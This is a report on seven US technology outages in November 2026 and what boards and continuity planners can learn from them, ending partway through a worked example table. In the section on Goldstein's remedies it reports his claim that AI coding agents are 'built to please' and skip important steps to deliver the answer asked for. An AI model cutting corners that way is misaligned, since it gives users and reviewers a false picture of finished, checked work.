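# Lessons for boards and business continuity from the US technology outages of November 2026

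## What failed between 12 and 17 November 2026, and the causes given

Seven separate technology failures hit large US organisations between Thursday 12 November and Tuesday 17 November 2026. The first took down much of Microsoft 365, the subscription package of email, document and meeting software that many offices use. On Friday the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs US air traffic control, halted departures across the country. Workday, whose software handles payroll and staff records for other employers, went offline that evening. On Monday United Airlines held its departures for part of the day, and JPMorgan Chase bank customers had trouble moving money. On Tuesday several Apple services failed, and maintenance disrupted internal systems at the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency.

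Secretary of State Marco Rubio said officials had no evidence linking the November outages to one another or to a malicious actor, according to EconoTimes' *Separate U.S. Technology Failures Disrupt Flights, Email and Banking* (2026), which cites the Associated Press. Rees (2026), in *FAA Ground Stop, Microsoft 365, Chase and NSA Outages*, examined four of the cases and found a different, mostly mundane cause for each. To many people, seven failures in six days looked like an attack. Others attributed the outages to hurried fixes for flaws that AI had found, but that claim needs its own evidence.

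The operators varied widely in how much they explained. Microsoft published a formal *Post Incident Report* (2026). Workday posted a notice for its customers, and Digital Matters' *Workday Outage* (2026) reconstructs the events from copies that some customers put on public pages. The FAA's network contractor, L3Harris, named a cause on 30 November, according to Hanson's *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* (2026). United gave no cause to the Associated Press, which covered the outage in Funk's *1.5-hour-long system outage forces United Airlines to delay departing flights* (2026). JPMorgan and Apple each gave about a sentence of explanation, and Kerravala's *Six days, six outages* (2026) quotes both. All times below are US Eastern.

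| Date | Operator | Duration | Who lost what | Cause given | How firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12–13 Nov | Microsoft 365 | 23 h 50 min | Email users worldwide; parts of Teams, SharePoint, OneDrive and Copilot | A defect dating from July in gateway servers, which extra traffic and reduced capacity set off | Firm on the defect: Microsoft's own final report |
| 13 Nov | FAA | About 4 h 45 min | Nearly all departing flights; 12,462 cancellations that day, some with other causes | Two incompatible types of router flooded the network with messages | Contested: the contractor's account, in Hanson |
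| 13–14 Nov | Workday | About 18 h by the company's account, over 26 h by one customer's | Staff of client organisations: sign-in, time clocks, pay records | The standby site connected to live databases | Fairly firm: the company's own notice, in Digital Matters |
| 16 Nov | United Airlines | About 1 h 40 min | Passengers on departing mainline flights | None; pilots reported missing aircraft weights | Symptom only, in Funk |
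| 16 Nov | JPMorgan Chase | Much of the day | Chase customers, and people at other banks dealing with Chase | A software bug in on-premises hardware | A short company statement, in Kerravala |
| 17 Nov | Apple | Over by 6 p.m. | Users of iCloud, Apple Pay, the App Store and other services | An internal update | A short company statement, in Kerravala |
| 17 Nov | NSA | Temporary, by the agency's account | Users of some internal systems | Planned maintenance | Agency statement in EconoTimes; further detail from anonymous sources |

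### Microsoft 365: a July fault and a November trigger

Microsoft issued a preliminary review on 15 November and replaced it with a final report on 20 November. Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) reprints the preliminary review, and 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* offers the final report for download. Microsoft dates the disruption from 11:20 a.m. on 12 November to 11:10 a.m. the next day, a total of 23 hours and 50 minutes.

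The fault lay in a gateway, a layer of servers between users and the services they want. When someone opens Outlook, for example, the gateway passes the connection on to Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service. In July Microsoft began installing a Windows fix that it had written for these servers alone. The fix had a defect that, as Rees recounts, caused lock contention under certain kinds of load. Many tasks needed the same internal resource, but only one could hold it at a time, so the others had to wait. The waiting grew worse on newer machines, which have more processor cores and so run more tasks at once. The fix had passed Microsoft's tests on weaker machines with fewer cores and a different mix of traffic. It then ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble.

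At 8:07 p.m. on 11 November, about 15 hours before the outage, an automatic failover (a switch from one set of servers to another) moved traffic from Teams, Microsoft's chat and meeting service, onto gateway servers that Exchange Online was also using. Nearly 14% of the gateway's capacity was out of service at the time, so each remaining server had to carry about 16% more than it would at full capacity, plus the Teams traffic. The North American working day then reached its peak. Microsoft maintains that these conditions together were within normal limits and would not have caused disruption without the defect.

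With the defect in place, servers began to freeze. The service automatically sent their traffic to the servers that were still working, the usual remedy when a few machines fail for unrelated reasons. But every server had the same weakness, so the extra traffic made more of them freeze. In less than two hours, more than 80% of the gateway servers had stopped responding. If traffic was spread evenly, each remaining server would have faced about five times its usual load.

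Microsoft also keeps barriers between regions, called bulkheads, to stop a failure in one region from spreading to others. Those barriers failed too, and an outage that began in the Americas spread to every region. In its preliminary review, Microsoft attributed the spread to an issue separate from the July defect that froze the servers, but had not yet explained that issue.

Recovery was slow for two reasons. Microsoft's ordinary tools for undoing a change are suited to recent changes, and the faulty code was months old. Also, because of the backlog, servers that engineers restored at about 6:55 p.m. on 12 November ran well at first but froze again once traffic reached them. At 2:20 a.m. engineers started reverting the code, and they brought servers back in batches, beginning with Asia Pacific and then Europe. Webmail was normal worldwide by 9:17 a.m.

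Some accounts give a longer outage because they count until Microsoft declared the incident resolved. The disruption ended at 11:10 a.m. on 13 November, but Microsoft kept monitoring and clearing delayed email. According to 365Fanatic's timeline, it declared the incident resolved at 11:15 p.m. that night, almost 36 hours after the start. During the disruption, access was intermittent and varied by region and type of connection, and Teams chats and meetings worked for most people. Incoming email arrived late, but Office Watch found that none was lost.

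Microsoft's explanation changed. On 13 November, Rees notes, the company blamed a problem during an earlier upgrade of network capacity. Two days later it named the July defect and attributed the missing 14% to an unrelated fault on the previous day. Its final report attributed the missing capacity to planned maintenance. Microsoft's account of the defect has not changed since 15 November, and the defect is the best-documented cause in the series, but the reason the gateway was short of servers that morning is less certain.

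Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug*, and Kerravala both give the widely repeated figure of 74 countries hit by the Microsoft outage. Heer (2026), in *The Microsoft Outage Is a Warning for the World*, traced this figure to Downdetector, a website that collects complaints from users, rather than to Microsoft. It counts the countries from which somebody reported a problem. It does not measure how many people in each country lost service, and it could easily miss countries with few Downdetector users.

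### Workday: the standby site reached the live data

On Friday 13 November, Workday staff were checking weekly maintenance on the company's disaster-recovery site, a standby set of systems that can take over if the main ones fail. According to a Workday notice that Washington University in St. Louis passed on to its users, services at that site "unexpectedly connected to Production databases", which hold customers' live records. This left data "in an inconsistent state", meaning records no longer matched as they should. Customers could get errors when they tried to access the system.

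Workday responded by putting all customers on WD1, one of its main data centres, into maintenance mode. Much of the downtime was therefore a deliberate closure while the company investigated and repaired the data. People at the affected organisations could not sign in, clock in or out, look up their pay, ask for leave or finish choosing their benefits. It remains unclear how services on the standby side were able to reach live databases. Digital Matters calls the episode a disaster-recovery test that touched production, which is a fair description, though Workday itself described the work more narrowly as validating maintenance.

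Emerson College, another customer, said Workday took the system offline at 5:15 p.m. A Workday spokesperson said service was back by 11 a.m. on Saturday, just under 18 hours later. Washington University closed its incident at 7:49 p.m. on Saturday, more than 26 hours after the start. Both times can be right, since a customer may want to check its own records and connections before closing an incident.

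It is less clear how far the outage reached. The notice listed only WD1, while a spokesperson told the television station ABC10 that the disruption affected two data centres. Kerravala puts the number of affected companies at more than 10,000. Workday advertises more than 11,500 customer organisations and had not said how many of them the outage hit, so his figure may well reflect the size of the customer base, and the number locked out was probably lower.

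### The FAA: a flood of messages and a dispute over routers

At about 3:30 p.m. on 13 November the FAA's telecommunications network became unstable, disrupting 17 of the 22 centres that guide aircraft between airports. An early report, *FAA issues nationwide ground stop for all U.S. airports* (Rose, Kim and Chappell, 2026), quoted Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy as saying that the problem affected all the centres. The government ordered a ground stop, which keeps aircraft from taking off. The FAA's *Nationwide Ground Stop* describes this as a precaution.

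Traffic resumed at 8:15 p.m., 4 hours and 45 minutes after the first instability. Reuters' *L3Harris blames router ‘incompatibility’ in US ground stop* (2026) rounds this up to about five hours, while Rees gives 4 hours and 20 minutes. Some of the difference is probably due to counting from the order to stop flights instead of from the fault.

The FAA said its network was receiving 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds. It first looked at two remote sites, a radar station in Amarillo, Texas, and a radio site in El Dorado, Arkansas, where L3Harris was installing a new router. On 16 November officials were still considering user error, an installation problem and a faulty router as possible causes, according to EconoTimes' *FAA Network Instability Disrupts 17 Centers, Prompts Nationwide Ground Stop* (2026). Richardson's *FAA halting installation of new routers after communications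 failure* (2026) reported that the agency then stopped installing new routers.

L3Harris gave a fuller explanation two weeks later. It said that two types of router in the network were incompatible, and that a recent change of one circuit from copper wire to fibre had made the problem worse. The routers then produced a "flooding" of messages that overwhelmed the network. The company said it had taken immediate steps to prevent a repeat and had asked the router's manufacturer, which it did not name, for a software change.

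This account is tentative, partly because L3Harris was responsible for the network and has an interest in who is blamed. Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), which made one of the devices that L3Harris installed, told Burke (2026), in *L3Harris Technologies*, that its device performed "exactly as it was configured and did not fail", and that HPE does not make the router awaiting a software change. A person familiar with the inquiry told The Washington Post that investigators had reached no final determination, according to EconoTimes' *L3Harris Says Router Incompatibility Triggered FAA Nationwide Ground Stop* (2026). The FAA's administrator, Bryan Bedford, has concluded more broadly that the old network needs replacing, according to The Straits Times' *L3Harris blames router incompatibility in US ground stop* (2026). That may be true whichever router was at fault. Most of the accounts given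 are consistent with a flood of messages while the contractor was installing new equipment.

Sources differ more on how many flights were affected than on the hours of the ground stop. The FAA reported about 12,462 cancellations on 13 November and warned that the ground stop did not cause all of them. Burke gives nearly 10,000 cancellations for the stop and its aftermath, and Richardson nearly 20,000. Reuters counts more than 18,000 flights and 1.5 million passengers "disrupted", with delays and cancellations over three days. The Reuters count does not contradict the FAA's, because disruption is a wider category than cancellation. The FAA's figure, with its caveat, is the safest to use for a single day.

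### United, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the NSA

Pilots need an aircraft's final weight, including fuel, baggage, cargo and passengers, to work out whether and how it can take off safely. *‘Widespread System Outage’ Snarls United Flights* (Ewing, 2026) reported that United crews at several airports could not get those figures on 16 November. Flights already in the air continued, as did United Express, the airline's regional network. United fixed the problem about an hour and 40 minutes after pilots first reported it and said it saw no sign of a cybersecurity issue. The account of missing weights comes from what pilots told controllers, and the reason the figures were missing is unknown. A failure of Unimatic, a United system that feeds the weight calculations, delayed more than 1,000 flights in August 2025. United would not tell Funk whether Unimatic was involved this time.

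JPMorgan also gave little detail. The bank blamed a software bug in on-premises hardware, meaning machines in its own buildings rather than rented cloud capacity, and said the bug delayed some transactions. Kerravala describes a more serious outage in which customers could not log in or move money for much of the day and had trouble with transfers through Zelle, a payment service that many US banks share. The effects reached people with no Chase account. U.S. Bank said its own systems were not directly affected but that transactions involving another institution could be late. Processing returned to normal later on Monday.

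Apple attributed its failures of 17 November to an internal update. The company did not describe the update or say how many users were affected, and its status page showed every listed problem as resolved by 6 p.m.

The NSA said that planned maintenance had temporarily affected some internal systems and that its mission-critical capabilities kept running. Press reports described trouble on the agency's classified internal network, but Rees points out that this detail came from anonymous sources. Outsiders can do little to check either account.

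Rees observed that at least three of his four cases followed a change to a working system. Adding Workday's maintenance and Apple's update brings the count to five of the seven. The count is approximate because Microsoft made its change more than three months before it caused harm, and the cause of the FAA's failure is still in dispute. JPMorgan and United have disclosed too little for their failures to be classified.

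### Reliability, resilience and related terms

Reliability is how rarely a system fails, and by that measure Microsoft's July fix looked sound for three months. Resilience is how well an organisation keeps working, and recovers, when a system does fail. United's pilots once calculated weights with pencil and paper and radioed in the numbers. Computers now do this and load the results into the aircraft, so losing one system for 100 minutes held up departures. Steve Arroyo, an aviation safety expert who used to fly for United, told Funk that the airline was right to wait, since a wrong weight is dangerous. Better software might make such failures rarer, but United would need a second trustworthy source of the figures to dispatch flights safely during one.

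Resilience measures can also do harm. On 12 November, Microsoft's automatic rerouting, which is meant to keep email running when servers fail, spread the failure from one server to the next.

Business continuity means the plans and practice that keep essential work going during a disruption. An employer whose staff could not clock out through Workday that Friday evening needed another way to record their hours and, later, to enter them for payroll. Disaster recovery is the narrower, technical job of restoring failed computer systems and data, usually from a standby copy. The employer could handle its own business continuity, but only Workday could carry out the disaster recovery, and the problem had started in Workday's disaster recovery equipment.

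A security fix, or patch, is a software change that closes a flaw an attacker could use. On 16 November, in an incident separate from the outages, an intruder exploited such a flaw in the signup process of a product from Optimizely, whose tools let businesses test versions of their web pages. The intruder added malicious code to some customers' projects. Optimizely said this affected fewer than 5% of its customers and that it removed the code the same day. Microsoft's July change was a fix for its gateway servers, but not necessarily a security fix. Both kinds of fix change a working system and can introduce a defect that testing misses.

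## The case that boards measured AI returns and neglected reliability

Most of the November outages with a stated cause followed a change to a working system. In *The massive (AI?) cyber outages revealed every board's blind spot on ROI* (return on investment), Goldstein (2026) treats this as a warning to company directors. Goldstein argues that boards spent 18 months asking their technology staff for more AI, while the duller work of keeping existing systems stable and secure fell behind.

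### Who is making the argument

Brett Goldstein is a research professor at Vanderbilt University who specialises in cybersecurity and AI. He directs a group there that develops ways to protect services such as energy, water and communications, according to the Vanderbilt Institute of National Security's *Wicked Problems Lab* page. He was previously chief data officer and then chief information officer of Chicago, and chief technology officer of the investment firm GCM Grosvenor (Code for America, *Brett Goldstein*). *Brett Goldstein Named Defense Digital Service Director* (Edwards, 2019) reported his appointment as head of a technology team inside the Pentagon, which he left in 2021. He has held the kind of post whose incentives he now criticises.

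Brett Goldstein's article of 3 December is an opinion piece. Fortune lists it under Commentary on his author page (*Brett Goldstein*), and its commentaries carry a notice that the opinions are solely those of their authors (Fortune, 2026).

Goldstein had already written two Washington Post articles about weak points in the country's technology. The first appeared on 12 November, hours before the Microsoft outage, and *Pentagon Vet Who Predicted Outage Chaos Issues Darker Warning* (Forster, 2026) credits him with a prediction. *Tech outages are "gentle" compared to what could come* (Backus, 2026) reports that in the second, published the following Tuesday, he called the outages a "gentle" warning because every system had come back. He feared that attackers would soon deliberately cause the kind of outages that contractors had caused by accident, and he wanted national laboratories and AI companies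 to search aviation, power and payment networks for weaknesses. By December he had turned his attention from the federal government to company boards. The timing of his first article won him attention, but it isn't evidence that he is right about boards.

### Four problems and what Goldstein would do about them

The commentary addresses directors and describes four problems that their technology teams face. The first is technical debt, the later cost of shortcuts and postponed maintenance in software. Goldstein includes in this a lack of refactoring, the work of reorganising old code so that it is safer to change, without altering what it does. Customers cannot see the results, so the work is easy to put off. He writes that for years teams worked on new features, and stable, secure code was "what you would get to later".

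Suppliers are the second problem, because a company may know that a vendor holds a certification and still not know how the vendor builds or changes its software. Goldstein thinks customers learn little from a certificate about whether the vendor would withstand scrutiny from an AI model. He believes such a model analyses code faster, and arguably better, than any auditor.

Goldstein considers the third problem, incentives, the most important. He writes that technology teams have spent a year and a half hearing a single question from their superiors, "how much AI". Boards pushed teams to deploy chatbots and AI workflows, and AI adoption is "probably a line on your CTO's performance review". Some companies then adopted vibe coding, in which people describe the software they want and an AI model writes it, often with little checking of the result. Goldstein asks whether anyone made sure this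 code was secure. By his account, boards got the speed they asked for, but the way their systems fit together became increasingly disordered.

The fourth problem is the number of security fixes to install. He gives the example of November, when Microsoft fixed nearly 1,100 flaws. In his own jobs he used to let patches "bake in" while other companies found out what the patches broke, but he thinks nobody can safely wait now.

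Goldstein wants companies to match their AI adoption with "an equal investment in stability, sustainability and security", not to stop adopting AI. He tells boards to fund this work even though much of the spending will show no return on any dashboard, because its benefit is the failures it prevents. He also tells them to stop "blindly grading" technology leaders on how much AI they have adopted. He argues that whether the company's systems stay up is an equal if not better measure.

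Goldstein's other rule is that a person who understands the system must approve whatever goes into production, meaning the live systems that staff and customers use. The rule targets AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. He describes an agent as "built to please" and expects it to skip an important step to deliver the answer its user asked for.

### What the KPMG survey measured

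Goldstein cites a survey by the US arm of KPMG, an accounting and consulting firm, as evidence that companies' basic systems are in poor shape. He writes that 40% of US technology leaders reported weekly disruptions from weaknesses in foundational IT systems, and that 62% said pressure to deliver quickly and cheaply had forced trade-offs in areas including security. Both figures are in KPMG's *From automation to AI* (2026), but they are weaker evidence for his claim than they seem.

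KPMG questioned 648 people in the US, half of them top executives and half one or two levels below. They worked for organisations with annual revenue of at least $100 million and an average of 11,303 employees. KPMG (2026) published the exact wording of the questions in a set of slides in January.

The 40% agreed that "flaws in our foundational enterprise IT systems" disrupted business as usual every week. KPMG also calls these disruptions glitches, and the statement set no minimum size, so a respondent could have been thinking of a slow payroll system or a morning without email. The share had fallen from 58% a year earlier, when KPMG surveyed 400 people in the US. The drop is too large to be chance alone, though a different mix of respondents may explain some of it. If companies had been increasingly neglecting their basic systems, one would expect the figure to rise.

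The 62% is harder to interpret. The statement was that technology programmes, in aiming to be "as cost-effective and fast as possible", make trade-offs that harm "other areas, such as security, scalability and data standardization". A respondent could agree while thinking only of data standardization. KPMG's wording mentions neither AI nor the board, and it describes an aim, which Goldstein recasts as pressure that left people no choice. The slides list the statement under a question about frequency but don't show how often the trade-offs had to happen for an answer to count towards the 62%.

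KPMG's report also gives 44% for a nearly identical statement, again for US respondents, and does not explain the difference. The slides repeat the 62%, so KPMG probably intended that figure, but directors should not rely heavily on it. The global figure was 69%, so US companies reported such trade-offs less often than the average.

The date of the survey is a bigger difficulty. KPMG did its interviews in July and August 2025. Goldstein's 18 months of pressure for AI would have started around June 2025, so any effect on companies' systems had barely begun when KPMG asked about them.

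In KPMG's survey, 56% of US respondents also said the cost of fixing technical debt prevented them from investing in new technology. This suggests that the debt is common, as Goldstein believes, but these respondents were saying that old systems held back new projects, which is the reverse of his account. Respondents were also as likely to plan budget increases for cybersecurity as for AI and automation (81% each). In support of his account, KPMG found that the planned increases favoured new technology over maintaining existing systems. Matteo Colombo, one of its consultants, said companies "aren't spending more on what they already bought". KPMG sells advice on both AI and technical debt, so it benefits when executives worry about either.

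### Did AI targets cause the outages?

Goldstein argues mostly that AI targets leave companies exposed to future outages, rather than that they caused the ones in November. His list of causes follows the organisations' own accounts: a months-old fix, a router installation, a disaster-recovery test and a software bug. He calls the week symptomatic of "a deeper problem to come".

In *Yes, all these tech outages are absolutely related* (2026), Tim Allen, principal engineer at a research data service of the University of Pennsylvania's business school, Wharton, says he believes that hype about AI indirectly links the outages. He does not blame a cyberattack. In his view, the hype has led executives into bad decisions, weakened the government's security and let software engineers become lax. He includes himself, admitting that he has approved code he should have reviewed more thoroughly.

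The published causes do not support his claim. Operators or their contractors have given some explanation for six of the seven failures, all except United's, and none of them has named AI adoption, AI-written code or staff cuts. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told Congress on 18 November that these were "separate service outages associated with maintenance and technical changes", according to Backus. Several of the explanations are only a sentence long, so an undisclosed AI connection is possible, but there is no positive evidence for one.

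Three of the cases are also some evidence against the idea that upkeep had stopped. Workday was checking maintenance, L3Harris was installing new routers for the FAA, and Microsoft introduced its defect in a fix. A budget for stability would pay for this sort of work. More of it may well prevent failures in the long run, but each job is a change that can go wrong, and extra money will not help much unless the changes also become safer.

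The FAA also fits the argument poorly because, like the NSA, it is a federal agency with no corporate board or shareholders. L3Harris has a board, but nothing in its account of the routers suggests the company had an AI target.

The FAA does look like a case of technical debt. Brady (2026) connected the ground stop with old copper networks in *A week of outages shows infrastructure can't be an afterthought*. She quoted Kate Johnson, chief executive of the network company Lumen Technologies, who complained that for decades "we've treated networks like plumbing". Johnson has a commercial interest in this argument because she is replacing Lumen's own copper with fibre. But if she is right that the neglect goes back decades, it began long before anyone was setting targets for chatbots.

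In *We Get the Infrastructure We Pay For*, security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) instead blames the neglect on the pursuit of near-term profit. Spare equipment and the means to recover from a failure cost money and feel wasteful until something breaks, so companies cut them. Schneier regards the outages as coincidences with no connection to AI, though he allows that the NSA will probably never reveal what went wrong there.

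Schneier's explanation is close to Goldstein's, but it rests on an older motive, profit. If profit is the underlying problem, a board that drops its AI target will find another reason to skimp on reliability. Schneier therefore wants regulation, while Goldstein relies on directors to change their own habits. The public agencies are a problem for Schneier's argument too. A reader commented on his essay that the FAA and NSA run on government money, and suggested that politicians also neglect maintenance in favour of more eye-catching projects.

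### Do AI targets leave companies exposed?

The claim about exposure holds only if boards pushed AI hard, that push drew money or attention away from upkeep, and the lost upkeep makes failures more likely or recovery slower.

Two surveys provide good evidence of enthusiasm for AI. KPMG's *AI Quarterly Pulse Survey* (2026) found in April that AI was a top investment priority for 96% of technology leaders, with average projected spending of $294 million over the next 12 months. *Companies going all in on AI could see their strategy backfire* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported that 64% of board members surveyed by Gartner, a research firm, said organisations should take greater technology risk to deliver shareholder value. Neither survey shows how many companies include AI adoption in a technology chief's review, and Goldstein's "probably" marks that detail as a guess.

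Not everyone agrees that companies have moved too fast. Lichtenberg (2026) argued in September, in *The secret truth is corporate America is moving too slow on AI*, that companies were already adopting AI too slowly, partly because of caution.

It is less clear that boards were measuring the returns on AI. *Why HR may be the bottleneck and the fix* (Stoller, 2026) cites an AI-Driven Enterprise Institute review of nearly 17,000 AI projects at S&P 500 companies. Only 3% reported a financial result, such as lower costs or new revenue. Among projects that named Anthropic or its model Claude, the share was about 2.5%, and most of the reported benefit was time saved. A project can pay off without anybody reporting it, so the share that paid off is probably higher. Even so, only 17% of the finance chiefs Gartner surveyed said that more than half of their AI projects had delivered measurable revenue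 growth or savings.

Many boards, then, may have measured AI adoption and assumed that returns would follow. This strengthens Goldstein's argument for investing in stability. He asks directors to fund it even though no dashboard will show what they gained, and judging by these figures, many of them have been funding AI with similarly little evidence of gains.

There is less evidence that AI took resources from upkeep. The strongest is probably KPMG's finding that new technology was getting most of the extra money. However, Splunk's *The Hidden Costs of Downtime* (2026) found that 79% of technology leaders considered downtime a higher priority for their organisation than a year earlier. Splunk sells software for monitoring computer systems, and organisations may call downtime a priority without budgeting for it, but the answer is hard to reconcile with simple neglect.

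A survey by the accounting firm BDO shows some sign of the "blind spot" in Goldstein's title. Directors were confident in their oversight, although technology was changing faster than they could prepare for (Geller, 2026, *Boards confident on cybersecurity, AI oversight, but tech changes outpace readiness*). But nearly half also thought that board members needed cybersecurity expertise, so many can see at least part of the gap.

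No published cause mentions AI, but Goldstein's defenders can reasonably reply that incident reports explain what broke and rarely discuss budgets or bonuses. Microsoft, for example, tested its July fix on weaker machines. Somebody may have asked for better ones and lost the money to an AI project, or nobody may have thought of it. A technical report would normally look the same either way, so the absence of AI from these reports is only weak evidence against Goldstein, and the reports cannot be used to support him either.

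A direct test would track outages at companies that graded their technology leaders on AI adoption and at similar companies that did not. Without such a test, the claim that AI targets leave companies exposed is plausible, but it rests mainly on Goldstein's experience and on general knowledge of how people respond to targets.

A board may not need to wait for such a test. Neely (2026), in *Outages are now a strategy problem*, argues that for directors, whether the cause was malice, incompetence or coincidence "matters less than the exposure". Neely, who advises boards, would ask whether the business can still trade for 48 hours when two of its vendors fail in the same week, and who is accountable if it cannot.

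The best defence of Goldstein is probably that old code and unexamined suppliers are dangerous whether or not an AI target produced them, and a director can address them without knowing why the FAA's routers failed. But the less his case depends on AI targets, the less reason it gives a board to single them out, and the closer it comes to ordinary advice about maintenance.

### How the remedies would work in practice

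The phrase "equal investment" could mean equal money or equal attention. Equal money would require the average technology leader in KPMG's April survey to find another $294 million. Goldstein also writes that "the plumbing gets the same budget conversation as the product", which suggests equal attention. That would cost much less and is easier to defend. Spending on reliability need not match spending on AI. A company with reliable systems may need to spend far less on them than on AI, while one with a network like the FAA's may need to spend more.

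Human approval would have done little about Microsoft's July fix, because a reviewer would have had to foresee a fault that Microsoft's own tests had missed. The approval rule seems better suited to the case Goldstein has in mind, where an agent skips a step and an experienced engineer would notice the omission at once. Even there, approval can become a formality, as Allen's admission shows. If AI lets a team write several times as much code, the company has to pay for more hours of review, or reviewers will start to approve code without reading it carefully.

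Uptime is also a flawed measure of technology leaders, because long outages are rare and a good year may be luck. Anyone judging Microsoft's gateway team in September would have been satisfied, even though the July defect was already in place. Grading on uptime also rewards leaders for delaying risky changes, including the security fixes that Goldstein wants companies to install sooner. A board could offset this by reviewing the backlog of overdue fixes alongside the hours of downtime.

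The grade would be most useful if it counted failures at suppliers. In November, a company with excellent software could still have lost its email for a day because of a fault at Microsoft. A board that looks only at the company's own systems would record no failure. If the board counts every hour in which staff could not work, whoever was at fault, the technology chief has a reason to arrange another way of reaching customers when email stops.

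## The case that each company must plan to lose a whole service

If a board counts the hours that staff lose to supplier failures, its technology chief has to plan for a day without a supplier. Kerravala, an industry analyst, argued on 18 November that outages are "a certainty to plan for" and that the plan must cover the loss of an entire service. Many companies prepare for a smaller loss, such as one server or one data centre. A spare server would not have helped a Microsoft customer on 12 November, because the fault was in gateways that only Microsoft runs.

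Shreyas Mysore, chief information officer of the insurance broker Lockton, told Kell (2026), "I hold my vendors accountable for reliability, I hold myself accountable for resilience." Kell's article, *After a week of outages that put IT resiliency to the test*, also describes how a health system and a law firm coped.

### Why the customer has to plan

Over a long period, at least one of a company's outside services is almost certain to fail for a whole day, though nobody can say that a particular one, such as Microsoft's email, will do so next year. Suppose a company uses 30 outside services, and each has a 1% chance per year of failing for a whole day. If the failures are independent, the chance of at least one in ten years is about 95%.

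Kretchmar (2026), a technology chief at the cloud company Akamai, argues in *Why Cloud Reliability Depends on Imperfect Software* that software built in many layers will always contain some hidden defects. Microsoft's July fix is a good example. His argument is a reason to doubt that suppliers can remove the risk.

Customers of Phalanx Technology Group, which sells Microsoft's products, had no email on the afternoon of the outage. Phalanx's president, Kelly Yeh, told Millward (2026), in *Microsoft 365 Outage: 5 Things We Know And Don't Know*, that failover measures should have worked during a prime business period. That is a fair complaint about reliability, and Mysore could agree with it, but only the customers could decide how to serve their own clients while email was down.

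The two responsibilities overlap because a customer's resilience depends partly on what the supplier discloses. Customers will probably wait out a fault they expect to last 20 minutes, but they will start telephoning people if they expect to lose the day. Mysore complained that Microsoft was slow to tell clients that the outage could have global implications. Microsoft has since promised faster warnings, according to *Email stopped for a day* (Heaton, 2026).

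Mysore's rule also assumes that the customer has an alternative. An airline cannot buy a second air traffic control service the way a law firm can buy a second email system. Airlines could prepare for the FAA's halt to departures only by deciding in advance how they would rebook passengers and get crews back into position afterward.

### What three organisations did

AtlantiCare, a health system in New Jersey, sorts its systems into tiers by how critical they are. Jordan Ruch, its chief information and digital officer, told Kell that clinical systems and core infrastructure always have at least two backups. Microsoft's tools were in a lower tier. When they failed, the outage slowed AtlantiCare's "ability to keep up with the demands of the health system". Ruch is now discussing more backup for them, partly because employees have come to rely on Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant.

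AtlantiCare still had good reason to put clinical systems first, because a hospital that loses email for a day is in a much better position than one that loses its patient records. Rubrik (2026) calls Microsoft 365 a "Tier 0 application", meaning that everything else depends on it, but Rubrik sells recovery software for it. The more useful lesson is that a ranking of systems goes out of date as people change how they work.

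The law firm Ropes & Gray had alternatives ready. Its chief information officer, Marsha Stein, told Kell that an emergency notification system reached employees while Teams was having trouble, and that lawyers used a secondary email system to contact clients. She said email was down for 18 hours, and pointed out that a law firm can't tell a client, "Sorry, we don't have any email, we can't help you". By the following Tuesday she was discussing with the firm's management committee what could have gone better. Other firms seem to have been less prepared. Law360's *Microsoft Outage Highlights Need For Law Firm Backup Plans* reported that firms of all sizes "scrambled to restore normal operations" on the Friday.

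Lockton's priority was for brokers to contact clients before clients contacted them, while the technology team kept the company's leaders informed. Mysore planned an incident report on the outage's severity and its effect on Lockton, with a checklist covering executive involvement, internal communication and possible improvements. He thought the board's full debrief could wait until its next meeting, in early December. That seems reasonable for an outage that was already over, though a board would want to hear sooner if the company had missed a legal deadline or lost a large client.

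These executives described their own preparations within a week of the event, and nobody has compared their organisations' losses with those of similar organisations that had no backup. Stein's account is the most persuasive because she names what failed and what her lawyers used instead.

### How to rank activities and trace what they depend on

AtlantiCare's tiers apply to systems, but it is safer to start from activities, because one system can support both trivial and urgent work. At a hotel in Brühl, Germany, on 13 November, a faulty dosing system put far too much chlorine into the swimming pool. The monitoring system detected the fault and emailed a warning, which never reached the staff. Sharma (2026), in *Last week's Microsoft Outlook outage turned a hotel pool fault into a hospital trip*, reports that 15 people needed assessment, most for irritated airways, and four went to hospital.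 The theme park that owns the hotel blamed the Outlook outage for the missing warning. The park has an obvious interest in that explanation, but even if it is true, the hotel had let a safety alarm depend on a single email service.

Anyone ranking the hotel's systems might have put email in the middle. If they had ranked its activities instead, "warn staff about the pool" would have come near the top, and somebody might then have asked how staff received that warning.

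A company can estimate how long each activity could stop before the harm became serious. That estimate helps it set a recovery time objective, the longest the activity may be down. The objective has to be shorter than the time to serious harm, because people also need time to act once the activity resumes. It applies to the activity even while the software is down. A customer cannot make Microsoft restore email in two hours, but it may be able to start taking orders by telephone in that time.

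Three tiers are probably enough for most companies, and each can call for a different kind of preparation:

- Tier 1 activities can stop only for minutes, so they need a second route that works automatically.
- Tier 2 activities can stop for hours, which gives staff time to start a fallback by hand.
- Tier 3 activities can wait for days, and usually for the supplier.

The company then lists everything each activity needs, including people, equipment, software and outside organisations. Gross (2026), in *Microsoft 365 outage underscores enterprise resiliency issues*, quotes a Gartner note that describes Microsoft 365 as "connective tissue" between staff accounts, checks on devices, security and AI tools. Microsoft listed more than a dozen affected services in its final report, including its cloud printing service, Universal Print. A company that planned to fall back on paper forms might therefore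 have had trouble printing them.

The list must also include customers and partners. Kerner (2026) reports in *When Microsoft went down, the phone picked up the slack* that the outage disrupted businesses that were not Microsoft customers. A company with a different email provider could write to a client on Microsoft 365, but the client might not see the message until the next day. Ropes & Gray's secondary email would have had the same weakness with some clients, and its lawyers would have needed telephone numbers to reach them.

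Heaton, who runs a small technology consultancy in Sheffield, suggests starting with a list of every alert sent only by email, noting who needs it and how quickly. His examples include failed backups, freezer alarms and warnings from security tools. Many systems can already send a text message or sound a siren, he writes, but nobody has switched the feature on. He advises sending a test alert to check that it arrives.

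### A worked example

A hypothetical food wholesaler has 250 employees and one cold store. A separate trucking company delivers its food to restaurants and hospitals each morning. The wholesaler uses Microsoft 365 for email and Workday for payroll.

| Activity | Tier | Recovery time objective | Depends on | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold-store alarm | 1 | 15 minutes | Sensor, power, internet, Microsoft email | Text message and siren |
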